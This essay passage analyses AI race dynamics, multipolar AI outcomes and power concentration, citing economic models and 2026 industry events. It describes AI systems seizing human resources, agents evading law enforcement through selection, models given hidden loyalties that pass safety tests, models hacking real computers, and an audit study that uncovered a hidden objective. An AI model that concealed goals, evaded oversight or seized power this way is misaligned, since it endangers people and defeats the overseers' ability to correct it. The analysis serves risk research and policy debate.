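The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that the weaker of two states sometimes wins. They found that the race is safer when both states' abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead almost settles the outcome. States compete less if they learn that one is far ahead, but they cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The paper quotes Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the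 atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real companies can also use information about one another to change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, with the danger depending on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

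In a later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, the firms always end up racing. If it is high, they can hold each other to a safe pace, and racing is no longer stable. In between, either can happen. A safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

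So it can be dangerous for a leader to learn how close its rival is, but useful for both to learn that the other has slowed down. An agreement on pace would require companies to show that they have slowed down, which they can't easily do without also revealing how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that firms agree about the danger. If they disagree, a company that considers disaster very unlikely would keep racing, and a more worried rival might then see little point in stopping.

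### Dividing the industry among more firms

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team's resources don't depend on how many rivals it has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and that each firm splits its share between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, is that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

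The economist Li Gan tried to estimate how large the effect could be. In his model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total danger by at least

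Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories and r is how much they discount the future each month. κ is how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. A rule binding every laboratory would require a reduction of only r.

The first term is larger than r partly because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and partly because it hopes to take customers from its rivals, which is no gain for the industry as a whole. With three laboratories, Gan's numbers give about 8.3 percent a month for a racing laboratory and 0.25 percent under a common rule.

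| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent risk for full-speed development from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. If the risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

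The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories, and each laboratory may slow down as more join after that. Total risk still rose with every laboratory Gan added, up to five, because there were more places for something to go wrong.

### When extra competitors do less harm

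In the formula s = μ/(ne), lower enmity (e) can make up for more teams (n). With μ = 1 and e = 0.2, five teams take every precaution. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a similar point, that racing matters less if coming second isn't fatal. The market so far seems to support him, since companies that lost the lead have kept competing and sometimes regained it.

Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing means defecting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that people may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But if companies think AI will soon speed up AI research so much that a two-month lead becomes decisive, they will treat second place as disastrous even if they are wrong.

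People may also cut corners when losing is bearable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and players tended to follow their opponent's choices. Each race had only two players, so the experiment can't show how adding a third would change the results.

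The experiment resembles an earlier model by Han and colleagues, *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, safe developers pay an extra cost at every step and move more slowly than unsafe ones, and the race can be short or long. In both the model and the experiment, the risk falls only on whoever takes it. A real AI disaster could harm everyone, so a company would have even less reason to be careful.

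A rival that catches up can make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the weaker one is not far behind, it may gamble on the technology to get ahead. Once it has caught up, it has less reason to gamble. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one has little chance of winning, it waits.

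Customers can also reward safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe, so companies selling them have to compete on safety too. This incentive is weaker for dangers that buyers can't see or that fall mainly on other people, such as a model breaking into a stranger's computers.

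Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay their products to learn from rivals' experiments, and sometimes release them too early in order to be first. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. This is a worry for AI because more accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes.

In Gan's model, the number of laboratories stops mattering if they all publish their discoveries immediately. None can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. Alexander's Dr. Amoral story suggests that open publication is dangerous, because the most careless developer can also use the published work. Gan accepts that publication is delayed in practice, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals, which his model omits, would read the results. His result is therefore a weak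 argument for releasing today's models, but it shows how much of the competitive pressure comes from the hope of a private lead.

### Can a careful leader pull standards up?

Some people argue that a careful company should try to lead the race because others will then have to meet its standards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer some support. According to UChicago Harris, they found that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

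Gan finds that when N equally fast laboratories are racing and one slows down a little, the others slow down too only if winning is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth anyway. That threshold is three times for three laboratories, eight times for four, and fifteen times for five. If winning is worth less than that, the others speed up. By this measure, a careful laboratory has less influence in a crowded race.

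A drastic slowdown by one laboratory lowers the risk more, but much less than a rule that binds every laboratory. In Gan's three-laboratory model, when one laboratory cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that would result if the same limit applied to all three.

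Jensen and colleagues modeled a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for the careful developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can afford both performance and safety. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. In the model, safety can become harder to achieve as systems get stronger, so a little extra computing power may raise performance faster than it raises safety.

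The careful-leader argument is therefore strongest when the leader is so far ahead that rivals can't compete, but by then the balance of power has failed. In a close race, the leader's caution helps only if rivals believe it will last, which is hard to do when they can't see inside the company.

### What developers did in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

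In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

This is the year's clearest example of a race to the bottom, because a company lowered a written standard in response to its rivals. The company behaved much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose caution depends on its lead over the runner-up. One close competitor was enough to prompt the change, so the case is better evidence about close races than about crowded ones.

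Both leading American laboratories slowed some of their work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

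In a simple race to the bottom, companies would not have paused like this, because each pause gave close rivals time to gain ground. But the summer pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. They also followed accidents that publicly embarrassed the companies. They are good evidence that a visible accident can make a company slow down, but weak evidence that a company would slow down for a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

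Calls for a joint slowdown came in September. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* recounts. Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

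Fudenberg and Koh write that Musk and Hassabis also supported slowing down, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need.

Amodei's case rested partly on the summer's accidents. Anthropic's models had attacked real computers because an outside contractor had left the models connected to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation. He argued that a slower pace would let companies operate more carefully, and pointed to commercial aviation as a competitive industry with a strong safety culture. Airlines are a counterexample to the idea that competition must lower standards, but they also have regulators, and their customers find out about crashes.

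David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that laboratories can slow down without anybody's approval, and that they were asking the government to protect them from competition. In the models, though, a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want rules for everyone because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Sacks could still be right about protection from competition, because the same rules might also keep smaller competitors out.

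Zuckerberg was the most prominent lab head to disagree. In August he had written that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, according to Axios. In September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can act cautiously without an agreement, but a joint slowdown among American companies would have been much weaker without Meta.

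President Trump also rejected the idea, saying that only China would gain. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the US could provoke such a race by rushing to win it.

### Competition law and the White House Accord

Even companies that wanted to slow down together might have broken competition law, which exists to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less or charge more. An agreement to delay better products can look much the same. Amodei argued that the companies would need at least a waiver, so that nobody could treat a voluntary slowdown as collusion.

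Gan notes that the US Justice Department already weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. He thinks regulators could distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But the two overlap, because a company that slows its research has more computing power to sell and can delay an expensive new model. An antitrust exemption would need limits on what the companies could discuss.

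On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that its controls work, appoint an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says even these meetings may raise competition concerns.

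The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits and lets each company choose its own pace. It partly counters the pressure to lower standards, because the companies accepted more outside scrutiny together and each has less reason to fear that rivals will save money by doing without auditors. But it did not restore a promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February, and by the end of September the companies had not agreed on when to stop building models.

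Writing in November 2026, Gan used his model to estimate what such audits could achieve. Suppose the audits persuade all three laboratories to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent. In the model, the laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and use 75 percent for capability research instead of 50. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall to about 4 percent if the laboratories also followed a common limit on capability research.

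The model doesn't measure how well auditors would do their work, so it could miss benefits such as catching a dangerous fault before an AI system leaves the laboratory. The accord's text suggests that governments might later make its four commitments law. That would stop a company from abandoning them when a competitor got close, but each company would still decide how fast to develop AI.

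## Could humans lose out even if the AI systems balance one another?

Suppose developers keep up their safety standards, several AI systems stay evenly matched, and none can overrule the rest. This balance protects the AIs from one another, but it protects people only if at least one of the AIs would lose something by letting the others take what people have.

### When somebody needs a weak player

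In *The balance of power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) worked out when a weak state is safe among stronger ones. In their model, each state holds a share of the world's resources, and any group with more than half can defeat everyone else and divide up their resources. A minimal winning coalition is a group that has more than half but would lose its majority if any member left. A state is safe only if it belongs to at least one such coalition, because otherwise the others can destroy it without losing an ally that any of them might need.

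A state can be safe in this sense and still lose some of what it has. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) explains that the theory distinguishes system stability, in which every state can guarantee its survival, from resource stability, in which every state can also keep what it has.

The table applies the model to three AIs and humanity, with humanity as a single player.

| Shares of the three AIs | Humans' share | Minimal winning coalitions | Does anyone need the humans? |
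| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33, 33, 33 | 1 | Any two AIs | No |
| 45, 30, 15 | 10 | 45 + 30, 45 + 15, 45 + 10, 30 + 15 + 10 | Yes |
| 39, 33, 18 | 10 | Any two AIs | No |

In the second row, the largest AI needs one partner, and the humans with 10 would be as useful to it as the second AI with 30. The two smaller AIs can't defeat the largest one without the humans. If the two largest AIs plan to attack, the humans can offer 5 of their 10 to the largest. It then has exactly half, so nobody can defeat it. It couldn't have gained more by fighting, because its partner would never let it pass half and become able to defeat everyone. The humans keep the other 5 and survive.

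In the third row, the humans still have 10, but the AIs are more evenly matched and any two of them can win without help. With three equal AIs, the humans would need more than 25 to affect the outcome. With two AIs, the humans need only a share larger than the gap between the two AIs. So the most even balance among the AIs is not always the safest for people.

The model treats people as one player, which is optimistic, because billions of people would have to agree on which AI to support and who should give up the 5. It also assumes that the AIs will take whatever they can, which is pessimistic. If the AIs resisted every seizure, even a player that nobody needed would be safe. They might do so out of self-interest, since an AI that took the humans' single unit in the first row would have 34 and become a little more dangerous to the other two. But if each AI took a third of the unit, none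 would gain on the others or have a reason to object.

### The colonial comparison

European powers often divided territory in this way. Russia, Prussia and Austria shared out Poland between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none would gain too much on the others. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and invited no African ruler. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914, and they took it without a major war among themselves. Their balance of power worked quite well for most of that time, but it didn't protect Africans from conquest.

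Some weaker peoples did better by being useful to a stronger one. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent because Britain and France both preferred to have it between their colonies, though it had to give large territories to each. For much of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, bargained with both the British and the French in North America. They lost much of their influence after 1763, when France gave up Canada and Britain no longer had to compete for their support. Rivalry between stronger countries could also help weaker ones get weapons. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 with rifles it had bought from several European countries, including Italy.

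The comparison with colonialism leaves out how people would come to have so little. Colonial powers arrived from outside with stronger armies, whereas AI systems start out in data centres that people own and under laws that people wrote. If people kept most of the world's resources, they wouldn't have to worry about which AI needed them. The colonial cases are a better guide to what could happen once people had lost most of those resources.

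People might also be less useful to AIs than Africans were to Europeans, who depended on local workers and taxes. Where settlers wanted the land but had little use for the inhabitants' labour, as in Tasmania, the inhabitants usually fared even worse. But developers can try to train AIs to care about people's welfare, which nobody could do with colonial governments.

### The automated economy

People could lose most of their share without anybody taking it by force. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells such a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Several companies sell software that can do a manager's job, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that keep human managers make decisions more slowly and fall behind, so nearly everyone buys the software. Construction, materials and utilities companies that are mostly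 automated start trading with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who retire on generous terms.

At this stage people are doing well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. Regulators are left with few useful records, and they struggle to bring a case against companies that keep prices so low. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. The software aims at something like maximum production, but its real goals are encoded in parameters that nobody can interpret.

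By the time everyone agrees that these goals are dangerous, the companies' sites are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

No company in this story attacks another or grows strong enough to overrule the rest. Critch also tells a version in which software replaces the engineers before the managers, and another in which banks automate to keep up, regulators demand detailed reports, and companies move to countries with looser rules. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. All the versions end the same way, and Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. He therefore doubts that correcting or shutting down particular AIs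 would be enough, and wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

The weak point in Critch's scenario is that the companies have no clear reason to harm their own shareholders. A company whose AI served its owners could automate just as fast and pay them the profits, and the owners would want to keep their drinking water. Critch's ending therefore requires either that most of the companies' AIs have goals their owners didn't choose and can't correct, or that regulation fails.

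The second possibility doesn't require any misaligned AI. Suppose a hundred companies share a water supply, and each can earn its owners 3 by using more of it. Each company that does so costs the public 5, spread equally among the hundred groups of owners, so its own owners bear only 0.05. If all the companies do it, each group gains 3 and loses 5. Governments usually prevent this with environmental law, but in Critch's third version they compete to weaken their laws.

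### Selection among AIs

Competition could also change what AIs are like. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, each generation somewhat resembles the last, and some traits help individuals spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three conditions. Companies use different models with different instructions, developers build new models from successful old ones, and customers abandon the models that do worse.

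Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught, so it will tend to do better. If agents like the second start as 1 percent of the population and spread 10 percent faster per generation than the others, they become the majority after about 48 generations. That takes about half a century at one generation a year, but less than a year at one a week. Hendrycks thinks that several generations might eventually pass within minutes.

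He calls the agents that win this competition "selfish", but he doesn't mean that their intentions are selfish. A cuckoo, for example, lays its eggs in other birds' nests without wishing those birds any harm. A balance of power wouldn't necessarily prevent AIs from becoming more selfish, because evenly matched AIs could all change in this way together. Variety among AIs helps them catch one another's mistakes, but selection also depends on variety.

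People do some of the selecting, as farmers do when they breed calmer cattle, and customers may well prefer obedient AIs. But customers can't see whether an AI is obedient as easily as a farmer can see whether a bull is calm. Hendrycks warns that an AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is, so customers' choices will favour AIs that look obedient to them.

Law enforcement can also reverse the advantage. In the example, if the authorities catch and shut down more than about 9 percent of the law-breaking agents in each generation, they spread more slowly than the honest ones. That seems achievable if the authorities can tell which agents are breaking the law, but selection would also favour the agents that hide it best. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He suggests designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that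 reward cooperation.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even if AIs broadly did what their owners wanted. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither could function without human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make coffee for ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because companies need their labour.

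If AI does the work, this money goes to somebody else. Like Ball, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which doesn't need its citizens' labour and taxes has less reason to listen to them. They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AIs can spread wouldn't need human followers to survive.

They expect the losses to reinforce one another. A government might try to protect jobs, for example, but the companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

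In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people account for 90 percent of spending and AI-run companies for the other 10 percent. If people's spending grows by 2 percent a year and the companies' by 20 percent, then after 30 years people are about 80 percent richer but account for about 6 percent of spending. Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs. Growth doesn't create more land, so if land goes to buyers in proportion to what they spend, people end up with about 6 percent of the land too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI to people who can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the remedy would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs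 are met.

People who own land or shares would gain from this growth, and governments could tax it to support everyone else. So the first outcome leads to the second only if people lose their property or their political influence, or never had much of either. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments have often seized property and taken away rights. Even the worst of those governments needed people, which limited what they could do and eventually helped bring them down.

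Oil-rich countries offer some evidence, since their governments can live on revenue that requires few workers. When companies found large oil fields off Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, the money helped an existing dictatorship stay in power while much of the population remained poor. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy with generous public services. That case is only partly reassuring, because Norway already had strong institutions when the oil arrived and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. It suggests that the rules a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

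The philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this theory describes a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues discuss many processes that worsen the problem and none that would slow it. In practice, people form movements, change laws and refuse to use technologies. In 2023, for instance, Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike.

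This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be smooth or inevitable, but the writers won because the studios still needed them. Strikes become less effective as AI gets better at the strikers' jobs, so people would have to act early. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to organise, though they don't examine social conflict closely. Jedlička doesn't promise that things will end well. He thinks the greatest disruption might come from how people react to the expectation of very powerful AI.

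### Would AIs uphold the law for humans?

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic, because he thinks AIs will need law to deal with one another. In "Prefer Law To Values" (2009), he compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need neighbours who share their values, as long as the neighbours are law-abiding enough to leave the retirees' savings alone. Hanson expects that people could prosper for a long time if the laws robots use to keep the peace among themselves also cover people.

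This would help people even in the first row of the coalition table, where nobody needs them as allies. If one AI took a person's land in breach of a contract, other AIs might wonder whether their own contracts were safe. They would then have a reason to object, even though they lost very little from the seizure itself.

Hanson's argument works only if the AIs can't easily make an exception for people. European states had rules for dealing with one another and applied different ones to the peoples they colonised, without making their own treaties worthless. AIs could likewise agree that property law covers only parties above a certain level of ability. Human retirees are also safer than people would be among AIs. Retirees can vote, and their younger neighbours expect to grow old and in many cases have living parents, whereas no AI expects to become human.

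Legal rights can also fail to protect the people who hold them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 the army began forcing the Cherokee west under a treaty that their own government had rejected, and thousands died. The Cherokee had a written constitution, good lawyers and a favorable ruling, but nobody with enough power was willing to enforce it.

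*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, concludes that competing AIs would probably be safer for people than a single dominant one. In its worst case, however, the AIs are powerful enough to have no reason to obey human law. People would most need Hanson's argument to be right in that situation. His argument would be more convincing if the AIs depended on the same courts, records and payment systems as people, because then they couldn't shut people out without disrupting their own business.

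### Would rights for AIs make peace pay?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs a direct interest in peace with people. "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) starts from the danger that Rendall and colleagues also describe, in which people and AIs each have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Both sides could then trade, and each would lose future profits if they went to war.

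Suppose an AI could seize property worth 30 by attacking but would lose 10 in the fight, for a net gain of 20. If trading with people earns it 3 a year, and it values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 in total, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. If AIs improve so much that the trade earns it only 1 a year, the total is 10, and it does better by attacking.

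The proposal therefore needs people to keep supplying something that AIs value and can't take by force. People could rent out land and data centres, but an AI that won a war could seize those. People's work is harder to seize, because it loses much of its value if the workers are dead or hostile. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, as long as the better side's time is limited. An AI might buy meals from a human cook so that it can spend its time on more valuable research. But if another copy of the AI costs almost nothing to run, that copy can cook the meals.

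An AI also has to believe that its rights will last. If a government can cancel them whenever it likes, the AI may prefer to attack while it has the chance. People have a similar problem, because an AI that respects their property while the two sides are evenly matched may stop once it is much stronger. Salib and Goldstein's system could help by getting both sides used to relying on the same courts, but the stronger side can ignore a judgment unless someone else can make it comply.

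The proposal could also speed up the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues. AIs that can own property can save and invest, perhaps faster than people do, and their share of the economy could grow every year without any of them breaking a contract. Governments could tax them or limit what they may own, but heavier limits would leave the AIs with less to lose from a war, so protecting people from gradual loss in this way could make war more likely.

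### Could people keep influence through AIs they own?

Others expect people to stay influential because their own AI agents will act for them. Zuckerberg's plan to devote most computing power to people's goals is one version of this idea. If it worked, people's share in the coalition table would include their agents' strength, so it would be more than 1 or 10. A person with no time to study a contract or a new law could send an agent to negotiate, and agents could organise millions of people far more cheaply than a union or political party can.

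The agents would have to be loyal. If they share a flaw, or cooperate with other AIs against their owners, people's 60 percent of computing power might be used against them. The agents would also need enough hardware to compete with those of companies and governments, because an agent running on a phone would be little help against one that fills a data centre.

A person can also own an agent without understanding what it does. Similarly, a child can own a fortune while a trustee makes every decision about it. Courts can make trustees explain what they did with the money and can replace dishonest ones, so this arrangement often works even for people who have no power. But it depends on judges being able to follow the accounts. With AI agents, people might need other AIs to check the accounts, and those AIs would have to be independent of the agents they were checking.

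People without an agent or property would need somebody with a duty to act for them, like the guardians courts appoint for orphans. Such guardians are only as reliable as whoever can dismiss them. If voters still choose the government, and the government can still cut off an AI's electricity or seize its accounts, even the poorest citizens have some way to enforce their rights. If that power passes to the AIs, people depend on some of the AIs voluntarily enforcing the law for them.

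## Would one controlling power, or many under shared rules, be safer?

If one authority under human control could enforce the law on all AIs, people wouldn't have to depend on the AIs' goodwill. They would depend on the authority instead, which might have bad motives or lose control of its own systems. Under other proposals, which are a compromise, several powers would stay independent but have to follow common rules.

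### One system against five

Whether several AI systems are safer than one depends on whether the sound ones can contain the flawed ones, but also on how likely each is to be flawed. Suppose each is safe with probability a, independently of the others. One system then turns out well with probability a, and five do so with probability a⁵ if all of them have to be safe. If defence is strong enough for any majority to contain the rest, the probability for five is

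a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a) + 10a³(1 − a)²

| Chance that each system is safe | One system | Five, if all must be safe | Five, if a majority must be safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 1% | 32% |

The French mathematician Condorcet published a similar result about juries in 1785. A majority is more reliable than one juror if each juror is usually right, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. So even with a strong defence, having many AIs helps only if each one is more likely to be safe than not. Someone who thinks each AI has a 40 percent chance of being safe should prefer one system to five, but should probably object to building even one, since it would have a 60 percent chance of ending badly.

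If the five systems always fail together, the chance of success is a, the same as for one system. Today's models share many mistakes, so real systems would probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. For example, with a = 0.8 and a strong defence, five independent systems would succeed about 94 percent of the time. If a common cause made all five succeed or fail together half the time, that would drop to about 87 percent.

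The model also uses the same value of a in both worlds, although competition might make every developer less careful. With a strong defence, five systems do better than a single system with a = 0.8, as long as competition doesn't push their a below about 0.67. A developer without rivals might become careless too, because no competitor would be looking for its mistakes.

The model also leaves out the owners, and a perfectly obedient AI can serve a tyrant. Suppose each AI has a 90 percent chance of doing what its owner wants, and each owner has a 70 percent chance of never trying to seize power. A single system then turns out well 63 percent of the time, and five systems with a strong defence turn out well 73 percent of the time. But if one of the five is stronger than the other four together, it alone decides the outcome, and the chance of a good outcome falls back to 63 percent.

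### The case for a single authority

A developer with no rivals can stop for a year to study a worrying result without losing customers. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a common rule lowered the risk of catastrophe much more than one careful laboratory could. A single authority could impose such a rule without negotiating it.

A single controlling power could also act against the worst actor. Several governments might each hope that another would deal with a terrorist's laboratory, or argue about whose police may enter it. One government with authority everywhere could send its own police and set a single standard for every developer.

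A single project would also give thieves fewer places to attack. If each of five laboratories has an independent 5 percent chance each year of having its best model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23 percent. Good security at the other four laboratories doesn't help once that has happened.

Even some writers who fear a single authority accept that centralising AI development could have safety benefits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) grants that it could reduce racing, allow more investment in safety and make models harder to steal. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against a single project, begins by conceding that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

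How the authority came to power would matter a great deal. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", some of whose believers hope that a coalition of democracies will pull ahead and then offer the rest of the world a deal. In the version by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the United States would wait until it was clearly winning, then promise China and others not to interfere in their affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on developing it themselves.

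This has the same weakness as the rising state's promise in Powell's theory of war. Once the winner is strong enough, nobody can make it keep its word. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, makes a similar point about companies. In its fast scenario, the first project to build AGI, an AI with general abilities like a person's, determines what happens next to the world. The project could give power back, if it chose to, by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders.

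### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues worry that the authority could fall into the hands of a few people, or one. A coup today needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside, but the number taking part can be small. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Replacing even a few battalions with robots that obeyed one person could remove this protection.

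A head of state might get such robots openly. As commander-in-chief, he could insist that they follow his orders, and in a crisis the army might accept the robots without deciding what they should do if an order is illegal. Even well-meaning people would find this hard to decide in advance, because people disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

A company executive would have to be more secretive. In the scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, he first replaces his engineers with AIs that obey him. He tells these AIs to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it on. Eventually the models design military robots, which pass every safety test and wait for his order.

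Davidson and colleagues accept that giving a model secret loyalties would be very difficult now, because training it to deceive takes a lot of technical work and the deception is easy to find. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams that could examine the training data found it, and the team that could only question the model did not. So auditors may be able to find secret loyalties, but only if the company gives them access.

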